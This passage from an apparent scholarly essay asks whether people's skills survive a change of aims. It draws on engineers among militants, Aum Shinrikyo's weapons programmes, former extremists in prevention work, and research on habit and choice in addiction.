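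*Engineers of Jihad* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2007) attributes the high proportion of engineers among Islamist militants to both outlook and thwarted careers. Engineering attracts more people who like clear answers and an orderly society, and in many Muslim countries it also attracted ambitious students who later could not find the work they had been led to expect. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good job prospects, had few engineers among its militants. In the West, engineers were present in violent right-wing groups but almost absent from left-wing ones, which is hard to explain if extremists only wanted technical help.

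Marc Sageman, who responded to Hertog's talk, doubted that the pattern holds everywhere and pointed to groups in Algeria and Morocco. He thought waves of terrorism tend to start in universities and that the share of educated members falls as the groups grow older. Crace (2017), in a review of the later book of the same name, objected that Gambetta and Hertog relied too heavily on one correlation and treated religion as little more than background.

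If Gambetta and Hertog are even partly right, a liking for order may lead someone first to engineering and later to an extremist movement. His skills and his new aim would then suit each other, though neither had produced the other. He might also have changed less than his life story suggests, because the movement appealed to a liking for order that he already had before university.

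## Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the quality of their weapons work

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that put trained scientists and doctors to work on chemical and biological weapons. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people, or 14 by later counts, and injuring more than 6,000. The group had also attempted several biological attacks, which apparently harmed nobody.

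Most of the extremists in the studies of education and military training used their training in a single plot, if at all, but Aum's scientists worked at their new tasks for years. They also ran two programmes under the same leader and with the same beliefs, so we can compare a success with a failure inside one organisation.

### The group and its scientists

Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, started the group in 1984 as a yoga and meditation circle with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, in 1985 Asahara taught that he and his followers could help avert a coming apocalypse, later that it was inevitable and only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

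The fullest account of the weapons work comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, the second edition of a report first published in 2011. They interviewed and exchanged letters with former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. These were some of the trained people who had joined:

| Person | Training | Work for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Physics at Osaka | Headed its "Ministry of Science and Technology" |
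| Seiichi Endo | Veterinary college, then research on viruses at Kyoto | Headed the biological programme |
| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's degree in chemistry at Tsukuba | Worked on chemical weapons |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medicine | Served as Asahara's doctor and helped with the weapons work |
| Ikuo Hayashi | Medicine; a senior heart specialist | Released sarin on one of the trains |

Hayashi had turned from curing people to killing them, like the doctor in Aristotle's example, but his part in the attack used none of his medical skill. The others are more informative because their tasks were related to what they had studied. But they were young when the weapons work began in 1990. Tsuchiya was 25 and Endo about 30, and although we know what they had studied, we have little idea how good they were at it.

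### A lethal programme and a failed one

The group's chemists made a weapon that killed people, but the group could not control whom it hit. Fox News reported that before the subway attack, members tried to kill the judges in a commercial dispute involving the group. The judges survived, but eight people in a nearby apartment building died.

The biological programme failed throughout. Members attempted attacks in 1990 and 1993, but as far as anyone knows, no one fell ill. Several members accidentally exposed themselves to what they had made and stayed well. Bleek considers the failure over-determined, meaning that even if the group had solved any one of its problems, others would probably have stopped it. This makes it hard to tell how much each problem contributed to the failure.

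Aum's chemical and biological weapons programmes were both secret and both served Asahara's prophecy, so these shared circumstances cannot by themselves explain why only the chemical programme succeeded. Danzig and his co-authors concluded that terrorists would probably find biological weapons much harder to make than chemical ones. Scientists with no religious commitment might therefore also have succeeded only with chemical weapons.

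The two programmes also shared staff. Endo, whose biological work had failed, helped to make the sarin for the subway attack. This suggests that he had not become incompetent at everything, although he could rely on a trained chemist for that work.

### The wrong man for the job

Endo's training didn't fit his task. He had studied animal medicine and then viruses, but the programme tried to use other organisms, and Bleek notes that he lacked practical experience with them. Tsuchiya, by contrast, had a degree in the subject he was working on. This difference in training matches the difference in results and has nothing to do with a change of aim. A virologist whose employer moved him to unfamiliar organisms would also struggle, as scientists tend to when they move far from their own subject.

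Danzig and colleagues found that Endo's rank rested on his religious standing and his success at raising money. This, not the mismatch, explains why he stayed in charge of a failing programme. Tsuchiya, the trained chemist, had little power. An ordinary laboratory would have been more likely to replace Endo or close the project.

Aum's faith evidently affected the quality of its weapons work through the way the group assigned jobs. This would have happened even if conversion had left every member's skills intact. A church that always picks its most devout member as organist will have bad music, even though nobody's playing has got worse. For the case to support the co-shaping view, Endo or his colleagues must have become worse at their work because their goals had changed.

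### Know-how and secrecy

Endo's inexperience was partly a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that the Allies could not get from captured German documents. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, considers the lack of such knowledge a major obstacle to making biological weapons. In a review of her book on the subject, Egert explains that people can put some of this know-how into words, but only when they work alongside someone and notice what needs saying (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). The rest is too complex or too unconscious to describe, and people pass it on only by working together for a long time.

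The book attributes part of Aum's failure to a change of site. The group moved its work from Tokyo to the area around Mount Fuji for security reasons and lost some of the know-how it had built up. The members presumably wanted the same things before and after the move, so a change of aim can't account for that loss. American and Soviet weapons scientists, who had not joined a cult, also had long delays and repeated failures when their governments moved work from one place to another. All these people seem to have had skills that were partly tied to a place and a team, like surgeons whose results depend on practice at a particular hospital.

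The partial view predicts that people will lack knowledge their old aim never required, but Endo would have lacked the same knowledge if he had taken the job for a salary.

Secrecy made the gap harder to close. A university scientist who gets stuck can ask a colleague for help, but Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's scientists had trouble getting second opinions because they had to hide what they were doing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that secrecy hampers covert programmes in general because it restricts how knowledge spreads among the people who need it. The need for secrecy also interrupted Aum's work. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the group dismantled its weapons facilities because it took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming.

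Any group planning mass murder has to work in secret, even one whose members have wanted to kill people all their lives. The harm that secrecy did to Aum's work is therefore not evidence that changing aims damages skill. Secrecy also affected the chemists, so it cannot be the whole reason the biologists failed, though it probably did more harm where the group had more to learn.

### Orders from above

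Asahara was difficult to work for. Danzig and colleagues describe rushed orders and inflated targets that led to accidents. Bleek attributes the 1992 revival of the biological programme to Asahara's whims, since no particular event outside the group had prompted it. At times the leaders dropped the main project to pursue other schemes, including a laser weapon, and even gifted scientists learn little from projects they repeatedly have to abandon.

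Governments have had similar trouble. In her introduction to the reviews, Eden mentions research on the failed nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya, where Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Gaddafi made demands that led frightened scientists and officials to give unrealistic estimates of their progress. An impatient ruler and fearful staff can evidently spoil scientific work without any religious conversion.

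Aum's scientists had reason to be afraid. In 1989 the group killed a member who had become disillusioned and tried to leave. Later that year members murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. People who had helped with such crimes could not easily go to the police. By the time the weapons work was well under way, some of the scientists may have been working hard out of fear, without sharing the group's aims.

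### Food, sleep and LSD

Aum's scientists ate badly, slept too little and regularly took LSD. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that the group's paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere was bad for scientific judgement. He suggests that cult-like organisations may be among the least suited to this kind of weapons work.

He is probably right about the atmosphere, but hunger and exhaustion would also impair nonreligious scientists. Nobody tested Aum's scientists on arithmetic, so we don't know whether their thinking had suffered in general. The group's chemists still produced a lethal weapon under these conditions, so competent work was possible.

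Rest would help to separate the effects of tiredness from those of a change in values. If a scientist's poor judgement came from lack of sleep, it should improve after a few quiet weeks away from the group, whether or not he still believed in Asahara. The prison interviews can't serve as this test because they began in 2008, thirteen years after the subway attack. By then the men had been through long trials and knew which projects had failed.

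### Devotion and doubt

The explanation most directly tied to the new aim is that devotion made the scientists less critical. Bleek reports that members were fascinated by ideas such as putting mirrors several miles across in space to reflect the sun's rays. Several went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for writings on machines that cause earthquakes. The physics graduate in charge of the group's science should have been able to see how unpromising these ideas were.

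In the biological programme, the group's own tests indicated that an early product didn't work, but members used it in attacks anyway. After repeated failures, Asahara recognised that the weapons had failed, but he blamed American officials. He concluded that they had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Nakagawa's story shows one way devotion might have grown. He was distressed after the murders of 1989, and the group confined him for a month with sermons playing day and night. He told Danzig and colleagues that this built his trust in Asahara, but his account does not show that he became a worse doctor or scientist. He was also looking back while under a death sentence, and he had an obvious reason to stress how much others had influenced him.

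It is also hard to tell a scientist who no longer sees a problem from one who sees it but keeps quiet, because they behave the same way. Keeping quiet was sensible in a group that killed a man for trying to leave. Abel, the fundamentalist who used to date rocks, could be tested by paying him for correct predictions. The nearest equivalent for one of Aum's scientists would be a private notebook in which he had recorded, at the time, what he expected an experiment to show. If his forecasts there were accurate but he showed false confidence in meetings, that would mean he had kept his judgement and hidden it.

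Secular groups can also stop criticising themselves. Psychologists use the term groupthink for the way insulated committees under a domineering chair talk themselves into bad plans, and they developed the idea largely by studying government decisions.

Selection may also partly explain why the weapons team was uncritical. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing the purpose of their work. Asahara presumably gave the secret work to people he expected to obey, and more sceptical scientists may have left early or never heard about the weapons. If so, the team could have been uncritical without anyone's judgement having changed.

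Devotion also helped the weapons work. According to Fox News, Danzig and his co-authors considered persistence the key to the group's success with sarin. Hired chemists might well have resigned after the first few accidents, whereas believers carried on long enough to succeed. Judging the scientists by results alone would therefore make devotion look like an advantage in the sarin work but a handicap in the biological programme, where the same persistence kept people working on something that was making no progress.

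### How each view can explain the case

A supporter of swappable goals would first argue that Tsuchiya presumably didn't study chemistry to kill commuters, yet his training served that goal once he adopted it. On this reading, the biological programme failed because its head never had the necessary skill, and no view of the mind implies that people can transfer skills they lack. The remaining problems, such as secrecy and lack of sleep, would be due to the setting. The case would then be a modern example of the old argument that medical knowledge can be used to heal or to poison.

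Supporters of the co-shaping view have a better reply than they may seem to. They already expect technical skills to survive a change of aim, as geometry does in Aristotle's account, so they can accept that a chemist could still do chemistry. They would point to the scientists' decisions about what to work on and when to give up. Checking a result properly takes some concern for whether it is true. If trust in Asahara had replaced that concern, the scientists had lost part of their competence along with one of their old values, and we should expect them to carry on after a failed test.

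Laboratory technique carried over but critical judgement did not, and the scientists lacked the know-how for the biological work from the start. The partial view seems to fit this pattern best, but the fit is weak evidence because the components were sorted after the results were known.

### Why the case cannot decide between them

Comparing two programmes in one group has a drawback that some invented numbers can make clear. Suppose that a programme has to score 50 points to succeed. With hired staff of the same training and under the same conditions, the chemical programme would have scored 70 and the biological one 40, because the chemists' training was a better fit and their task was easier. Let *c* be the number of points that each programme loses because its staff have changed their aims:

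*chemical programme = 70 − c*

*biological programme = 40 − c*

The chemical programme succeeds as long as *c* is no more than 20. The biological programme fails as long as *c* is more than −10, where a negative number means that the new aim improved the work. We would therefore see one success and one failure if the change of aim did considerable damage, if it made no difference, and even if it helped a little. The gap between the programmes doesn't help either:

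*(70 − c) − (40 − c) = 30*

Comparing two teams of believers cancels out *c*, the effect of belief, along with everything else the teams shared. If devotion did more harm in one programme than in the other, the gap between the programmes would change, but we could not distinguish this from a difference in how hard the tasks were.

The evidence lacks a comparison between Aum's scientists and others who had similar training and worked in secret but had not changed their aims. Government programmes come closest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that intangible obstacles, such as the difficulty of passing on know-how, held back Aum in the same way as South Africa's programme and larger ones. This gives some support to explanations based on the setting, since most government scientists were presumably just doing a job. But those programmes differed from Aum's in many other ways, and she was not trying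 to measure how a change of aim affects skill.

It is also uncertain how far the scientists' final aims changed. Ueshima, in *Aum reflects Japanese society in miniature*, suggested that clever science graduates were especially likely to see the limits of reason, much as doctors see the limits of medicine, and that they then looked for a simpler way to lead others to happiness. If he is right, some of them had wanted to relieve suffering all along and saw the group as a new way to do it, but his article was an opinion piece rather than a study of members. Still, someone who joined to meditate in the 1980s and was working on weapons a few years later might have wanted salvation throughout and followed the leader's changing instructions on how to reach it.

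The evidence on the failed programme is weaker than its detail suggests. Endo, who ran the programme, did not speak to Danzig's team, so the account of his decisions relies on what other people said about him. Earlier reports on the programme were also unreliable, and Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, presented them as a case study in how misinformation spreads from one account to the next. Researchers can no longer interview the men in charge, because Murai died after a stabbing in April 1995 and Japan hanged Asahara, Endo, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa on 6 July 2018.

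## Former extremists who work against extremism

Aum Shinrikyo's scientists took their training into an extremist group, while some people who leave such groups use what they learned there to fight extremism. Counter-extremism workers call anyone who has left an extremist movement a "former". The swappable-goal view predicts that formers will be unusually good at fighting extremism.

### What formers bring to the work

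Formers mentor people who want to leave a movement, speak in schools, advise the police and help with research. Each task should draw on something from their old lives:

| Task | What should carry over | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring people who want to leave | Persuasion, and knowing what leaving is like | The person may see the mentor as a traitor |
| Speaking in schools | Credibility, and skill at holding an audience | Pupils may enjoy the story and keep their opinions |
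| Advising the police | Inside knowledge and contacts | Knowledge goes out of date, and contacts end when the movement finds out |
| Research | Inside knowledge | People may retell their past to suit their new position |

Persuasion and holding an audience are skills. Inside knowledge can support a skill, while contacts are relationships. Credibility is an audience's judgement, so a former extremist can gain or lose it overnight without any change in ability. Tapley and Clubb (2019) note in *The Role of Formers in Countering Violent Extremism* that outsiders tend to find formers authentic, while people still in the movement may see them as cowards or traitors.

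Credibility also varies from place to place. In Northern Ireland, parts of society respect or at least tolerate former prisoners, some of whom have helped prevent clashes between neighbouring Catholic and Protestant districts. In Burundi, people have little respect for former combatants, whom they see as taking up and laying down arms for personal gain.

Tapley and Clubb add that formers who have given up violence but kept their beliefs can have more authority within the movement than those who have renounced both. This matters for separability because the formers with the most influence over their old comrades may be the ones whose final aims changed least. An Irish republican who persuades teenagers not to riot, for example, may want a united Ireland as much as ever. A former recruiter who has rejected the whole cause may persuade nobody, even if he speaks as well as he did before.

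### Jesse Morton's two careers

Jesse Morton made propaganda for al-Qaeda and later against it. He grew up in Pennsylvania with a violent mother, ran away as a teenager and sold LSD to Grateful Dead fans. He converted to Islam while in jail on drug charges, and a fellow prisoner who had fought in Afghanistan drew him to jihadism. In 2007 he co-founded Revolution Muslim, a New York group that published al-Qaeda propaganda online. The New Republic reports that the authorities eventually arrested at least 19 people associated with the group, mostly over foiled plots. Morton also helped start an English-language jihadist magazine with a glossy design meant to appeal to young Westerners.

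Morton fled to Morocco in 2010, after a colleague posted a threat against the makers of the cartoon *South Park*. He said he began to have doubts there as he watched the Arab Spring. The United States had him extradited, and in 2012 he pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to solicit murder, according to Medill on the Hill's *Former extremist Jesse Morton speaks out on radicalization* (2016). He served less than four years of an eleven-and-a-half-year sentence because he helped the FBI.

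As an informant, he reused his contacts, his reputation and his ability to sound like a believer. After his release he posted a video under his jihadist name and invited viewers to contact him. Old friends and new supporters of Islamic State both did. His reports helped convict a man who was trying to join the group in Syria and the friend who drove him to the airport. His contacts apparently believed him, much as the congregation of Adam, the unbelieving minister, believed Adam. The work ended in early 2016, after he was named in court and a newspaper exposed him. His contacts immediately became useless to the FBI, although he could presumably still sound like a believer as well as before.

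That August, George Washington University hired him as a researcher on extremism. He gave fluent interviews on national television but was soon using crack cocaine. Police arrested him in December and the university fired him.

In 2017 Jesse Morton founded Parallel Networks, a non-profit, with Mitch Silber, who had investigated him for the New York police. Two years later they launched a magazine that copied the layout of jihadist magazines but questioned Islamic State's legitimacy. Gulf News' *New online magazine aims to counter extremist propaganda* reports that the team publicised it through a Facebook profile that seemed to belong to an Islamic State supporter. Speckhard and Ellenberg (2020) report in *Jesse Morton* that he acknowledged using the same skills as when he was a recruiter. But he had learned one of his methods while leaving the movement. He talked to radicalised people about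 their own lives long before he mentioned ideology, as a reformed preacher had done with him in a Moroccan prison.

Morton clearly reused his old methods, but it is hard to tell how well they worked in either career. One Facebook user praised the new magazine, apparently believing it was real, but that doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The New Republic's reporter thought Revolution Muslim's website was amateurish. Silber called it authentic and said the group had been more important than people knew, but he had used Morton's case to defend police surveillance, so he had a reason to rate it highly. Arun Kundnani, who studies terrorism at New York University, points out that formers also have an incentive to exaggerate their past.

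Morton's reliability suffered more clearly than his ability to persuade. He had used drugs before he became a jihadist, and strict religious practice had kept him sober for about 14 years. He started drinking again while he was working for the FBI and no longer knew what his faith required. This gives the co-shaping view some support, because his self-control seems to have depended partly on the beliefs he gave up. However, he also had untreated bipolar disorder, his marriage was breaking up, and nobody had offered him rehabilitation. Any of these could have led to a relapse even without a change in goals.

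It is also unclear how much his final aims changed. He plainly stopped wanting what al-Qaeda wanted, but he told The New Republic that he had loved guiding people through LSD trips, and that the same liking for influencing others lay behind his radical preaching. If he wanted influence for its own sake, he may have kept that aim through both careers and changed only what he influenced people to do. The shorter prison sentence also gave him a reason to help the FBI whatever he believed. Jessica Stern, an expert on extremism who had championed him, accepted in 2017 that he had reformed but did not consider him reliable. He died in December 2021, aged 43, according to Devex's *A former jihadi on what ‘countering violent extremism’ gets wrong*.

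### Formers and police officers as messengers

Programmes often employ former extremists because they assume that current extremists will believe them. Koehler, Clubb and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Kill the Messenger*, tested this with a survey experiment in Britain. They recruited a representative sample of 2,618 people and kept the 2,082 who passed attention checks. Everyone read a short warning about far-right recruitment. One group was not told who it came from, and each of the others was told that it came from a former right-wing extremist, a victim of far-right violence, a social worker or a police officer. Participants then rated how trustworthy, accurate, fair, complete and unbiased the warning was.

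The researchers combined these ratings into a score on which 0 is the average for all participants. They also asked three questions about immigrants and other cultures to measure ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own group is superior. The first column of figures below gives the average scores. I have no need of individual answers to obtain the other two, which follow from the published estimates for people one standard deviation below and above average in ethnocentrism:

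| Source of the message | Everyone | Low ethnocentrism | High ethnocentrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | −0.09 | 0.19 | −0.39 |
| Former extremist | −0.08 | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Victim | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Social worker | 0.11 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Police officer | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

The police officer scored highest, and the former extremist's score was not clearly different from the average. Their scores differed by 0.22 points, which is small compared with the typical spread of 0.92 between participants. The messenger's identity explained only 1% of the variation in scores.

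Highly ethnocentric people found the former less credible than average, which is bad news for programmes that use formers to reach them. But they may have found the message even less credible when it had no stated source. The estimates for these two cases are:

*former: −0.08 + (−0.32 + 0.17) × 0.91 = −0.22*

*source not stated: −0.10 − 0.32 × 0.91 = −0.39*

Here −0.32 is the change in credibility for each extra point of ethnocentrism when the message has no source, 0.17 is the adjustment when the source is a former extremist, and 0.91 is one standard deviation of ethnocentrism.

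The experiment used a written message, so delivery and charm played no part, and it measured the value of the label "former", not anyone's skill at persuasion. Koehler and colleagues accept that individual former extremists may be very credible for other reasons. The highly ethnocentric participants were members of the public, few of whom are likely to have belonged to an extremist group.

### A former in the classroom

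*A former right-wing extremist in school-based prevention work* (Walsh and Gansewig, 2019) evaluated a speaker in northern Germany who had spent more than ten years in right-wing extremist groups, one of which he led, and had then led a criminal biker club. His session lasted about three hours and covered Nazism, present-day extremism and his own life. The researchers randomly assigned 25 school classes to hear him and 25 to a comparison group.

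Immediately afterwards, 90% of the pupils, who were about 15, gave him one of the top two grades, and 80% said they had learned something. About five and a half months later, the researchers compared 300 pupils who had heard him with 264 who had not. They found no significant difference in extreme right-wing attitudes. A small apparent reduction in delinquency disappeared once they allowed for other differences between the pupils. Those who had heard him were not significantly more likely to say they knew about right-wing groups (36% versus 32%).

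There was no sign that such talks made extremism look exciting, a risk that had worried a Swedish exit programme. Of those who had heard the speaker, 3% thought life in the far right would be cool, compared with 5% of those who had not.

The speaker could evidently still win over an audience. It is unclear whether he had lost any ability to change minds, because nobody knows how well he did it as an extremist. Walsh and Gansewig did not expect one three-hour session to change attitudes, so an excellent teacher might have had no effect either. To find out what his past added, researchers would need to compare him with a trained speaker who had never been an extremist.

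Observers at seven of his sessions noted that he described violence in detail but said too little about its effects on victims, and that he sometimes used degrading terms for minorities. A supporter of the co-shaping view might say he had not yet learned to notice what his new aim required. The degrading terms could also be old habits, as the partial view predicts. But he had no written teaching plan beyond his own schedule, and many untrained speakers would make similar mistakes.

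### Mentoring and private conversations

People who work with formers can reply that a survey and a school talk are poor tests of mentoring. A mentor may spend months with one person who already has doubts, and can adapt to what that person says. Tapley and Clubb think formers who have rejected their old ideology are better suited to working with people already considering leaving than with committed members. Koehler and colleagues also acknowledge that their message discouraged joining, whereas mentors mostly help people leave.

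The nearest test is a trial by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, described in *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018). Formers, survivors of extremist violence and professional counsellors sent private Facebook messages to people who seemed to support violent extremism. Of the 569 people they contacted, 112 replied and 76 exchanged at least five messages. Eight conversations, or 1.4% of all attempts, showed signs of a possible benefit, such as a person saying they had changed their mind.

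Formers were the most likely to get a reply, which is some evidence that they knew how to start a conversation with an extremist. But 26% of Islamists replied, compared with 16% of people on the far right, so a sender's success depended partly on whom they wrote to. Survivors had the longest conversations. Formers completed the fewest because they had other commitments, which had little to do with skill. Those commitments could still make them less useful, since the most successful sender was also the quickest to answer.

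Davey and colleagues found the experience of former extremists valuable on several occasions, and Koehler and colleagues cite earlier researchers who called the results of mentoring limited but promising. Practitioners' reports deserve some weight because practitioners see changes that a questionnaire could miss. But they also have an interest in believing that their work succeeds, and they rarely see what would have happened without it. A 2021 review found no study that clearly measured how effective formers are.

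A fairer test of whether skill carries over would compare former extremists who recruited with those who did other work, such as cooking, keeping accounts or putting up posters. Both groups can say that they were once extremists, so neither would have an advantage on that account. If recruiting skill survives a change of aim, the former recruiters should be better at starting and sustaining these conversations. The comparison would not show how much skill they had lost, because that would require a measure of how well they once recruited.

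### Why formers need training and supervision

Davey and colleagues recommended training, pay and pastoral support for formers, and Tapley and Clubb repeated the recommendation. In 2024 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague published *Standards for Employing Formers in P/CVE* (preventing and countering violent extremism), which practitioners and researchers from several countries had agreed on. According to the standards, formers' usefulness depends on the person, the programme and the political setting. The standards cover hiring, screening, pay, professional support and programme structure, in a field that ICCT says has little oversight.

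*On the Role of Formers in Violent Extremism Tertiary Prevention Programs* (McBride, Stern and Spurrell, 2025) describes a June 2023 workshop with 12 experts in the United States who had worked with former extremists. They discussed what qualifications and training formers should have, and how to protect and supervise them.

The call for training suggests that formers lack some skills. A recruiter learns to find out what a lonely young man wants, but does not need to learn when to refer him to a psychiatrist. The partial view predicts gaps like this, but anyone who moves into unfamiliar work has them. Davey and colleagues also wanted training and emotional support for survivors, who had not changed sides, and training for counsellors, who knew little about extremism. The need for training is therefore weak evidence that a change of aim damaged anyone's skills.

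Screening and supervision address a different problem, which is that a former extremist's new aims may not be settled. EXIT-Germany (2023), which helps people leave right-wing extremist groups, asks them to examine their past through discussions and writing. Whether they later do educational work depends on how they have developed. Morton, whose problem in 2016 was not a lack of training in public speaking, came to think that he had gone public too soon, and he distinguished leaving a radical group from full rehabilitation.

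A mentor who lets a conversation drop may not know how to continue it, or may no longer be sure that he wants to. If a short course in counselling solves the problem, he probably lacked a skill. If he already does well in role-play but keeps avoiding real clients, his motives or his health are more likely to explain it. Some formers will have both problems, and programmes that offer only a course or only supervision will address just one of them.

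## Does addiction turn a person's planning to a new aim?

Former extremists who take up prevention work have usually chosen their new aim, but people rarely choose to become addicted, and many keep taking a drug while wishing they could stop. Still, someone who needs heroin every day has to find money and a dealer and avoid the police. If they are good at this, they may be using abilities they first developed for other purposes, as the swappable-goal view predicts. But if drug-taking is closer to a reflex, the person may not be planning at all, and we can't use addiction to test whether planning can serve a new aim.

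### Choice, habit and compulsion

Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, compared three explanations of why people keep taking a drug that harms them:

| Account | What controls drug seeking | When it would change | What it implies for separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed choice | An expectation of how good the drug will be, and knowledge of how to get it | As soon as the person expects the drug to be worth less | Planning can serve the new aim |
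| Habit | A learned link between a situation and an action, whatever the drug is worth now | Only after the person has experienced the drug as worse | Little, because the person isn't planning to get the drug |
| Compulsion | A link of the same kind that has become fixed | Not even after bad experiences | Little, though the fixed response may get in the way of other aims |

Suppose a man buys heroin from the same dealer every evening, and a friend tells him that the dealer is now selling mostly chalk. If he is making a goal-directed choice, he goes elsewhere that evening. If he is acting from habit, he returns to the dealer and stops only after a few disappointing purchases. If he is acting from compulsion, he keeps buying from the dealer despite those disappointments.

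A man whose addictive behavior is habitual might still plan his work well, and his habits could include skilled actions. Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Bad habits–good goals?*, point out that skill concerns how someone performs an action, while habit concerns what triggers it. A smoker can roll a cigarette very neatly without thinking about it.

Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, doubt that habit or compulsion alone can explain addiction. People tend to act on habit when their attention is elsewhere, but addicted people are most at risk when they are thinking hard about the drug. Addicted people can also hold back when the consequences are clear. Smokers on a plane wait until it lands, and addicted pilots who would lose their jobs over a failed drug test are very good at giving up.

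### Testing for planning without feedback

The main way to tell planning from habit is an outcome-devaluation test. With smokers, it goes roughly like this:

1. The smoker learns that one response earns points for tobacco and another earns points for chocolate.
2. The researchers make tobacco less attractive, for example by letting the person smoke until they want no more.
3. The smoker chooses between the two responses again, but doesn't find out what they have earned until the end.
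4. If they now choose tobacco less often, they were planning. If they choose it as often as before, they were acting from habit.

The researchers withhold feedback because even a habit weakens once a person has received the reward and enjoyed it less. Without that experience, an immediate drop in responses for tobacco must come from knowing which response earns tobacco and wanting tobacco less.

Hogarth found 11 such tests on human drug users. Eight went against habit theory and three supported it. Three of the 11 tests offered tobacco as a reward, and in these, young adult smokers chose it less often after smoking as much as they wanted, seeing health warnings or taking nicotine through the nose. More dependent smokers showed no sign of adjusting less. This is fairly direct evidence that people can plan to get a drug.

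The other eight tests used rewards such as crisps, soft drinks or money, so they show whether drug users still plan for ordinary aims. One pair of results comes from an experiment presented in Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, which compared 72 people dependent on cocaine with 53 people who had no history of drug or alcohol abuse. The participants first learned which responses to pictures of animals earned points. The researchers then told them that some of the outcomes were now worthless. The cocaine users kept responding for those outcomes more often than the comparison group did.

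In a second task, the same people learned to press a pedal to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or the other. The researchers then disconnected one wrist from the shock device, which made presses to protect that wrist unnecessary. The cocaine users made no more of these presses than the comparison group. Hogarth therefore treats the first task as evidence for habit theory and the second as evidence against it.

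Hogarth also noticed that in all three tests that supported habit theory, the drug users, or the more dependent among them, knew less about how the task worked. Someone who never learned which response earns which reward can't use the information that a reward has become worthless, so they will seem to be acting out of habit. Hogarth thinks these participants probably weren't very engaged in the task. If so, the results reflect a problem with learning or motivation rather than a special tendency to form habits.

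A count of eight to three is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that addiction did weaken planning, but each test had only a 30% chance of detecting it. We would then expect

*0.3 × 11 = 3.3*

positive results, which is close to the actual three. If there were no difference at all and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect only about 0.6. Hogarth may be right about why the three came out as they did, but the count leaves room for a modest loss of planning in some drug users.

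Another nine tests used games like the one with islands and boats, in which people can plan by working out where each first choice is likely to lead. Four suggested weaker planning or stronger habits, though one of these results disappeared after researchers accounted for how quickly participants could think. Reviewers have interpreted this mixed evidence differently. Giannone and colleagues considered the human evidence for stronger habits in alcoholism limited, although weaker planning helped predict who would relapse. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* cites reports of weaker goal-directed control in alcohol and gambling disorders, often in proportion to the disorder's severity.

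The devaluation test can also make planning look like habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested 107 students after one or three days of training. Earlier researchers had devalued a snack by having people eat their fill, but a full person may still want to earn snacks for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues instead made the devalued outcome cost money. Most of the students adjusted their behavior, whether they had trained for one day or three, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The study was not about addiction, but tired or distracted drug users might misunderstand instructions too.

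### The case for habit and compulsion

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins have long argued that drug seeking begins as a choice, turns into a habit and, in some people, becomes a compulsion. Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, distinguish between seeking a drug and taking it. In the experiments on seeking, a rat presses one lever to gain access to a second, which delivers cocaine. Later, half of its completed attempts on the first lever bring a mild shock instead of access. Only about 20% of rats keep pressing, roughly the share of human users who become addicted.

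Brain research also supports this account. At first, a rat's cocaine seeking depends on a part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, also needed for goal-directed actions. After several weeks, it depends on a neighbouring part needed for habits. Drug-related pictures activate the lower part of the striatum in recreational users of alcohol or cannabis, but the upper part in people who are addicted.

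However, Lüscher and colleagues suggest that compulsive taking, as opposed to seeking, may come from overestimating the drug's value relative to the punishment, rather than from habit. A rat that did this would still be pursuing a goal. Hogarth applies the same explanation to most of the animal evidence. He found 15 studies that measured both how much animals persisted in using a drug despite shocks and how much they valued it on another test, such as how hard they would work for a dose. In 11 of them, the animals that persisted also valued the drug more.

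Human drinkers show a similar pattern. In a study of 127 students, those with more symptoms of alcohol dependence chose alcohol over food more often, but they were just as likely as the others to switch to food when the researchers delayed the alcohol or offered more food. Few of these students were probably severely addicted, so the result may not apply to severe addiction.

Some of the dispute is about what "compulsive" means. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* notes that some theorists use the word to mean habitual and insensitive to outcomes, while others use it to mean driven by the pull of drug cues or by bad feelings. A person driven by bad feelings could be planning carefully how to get relief.

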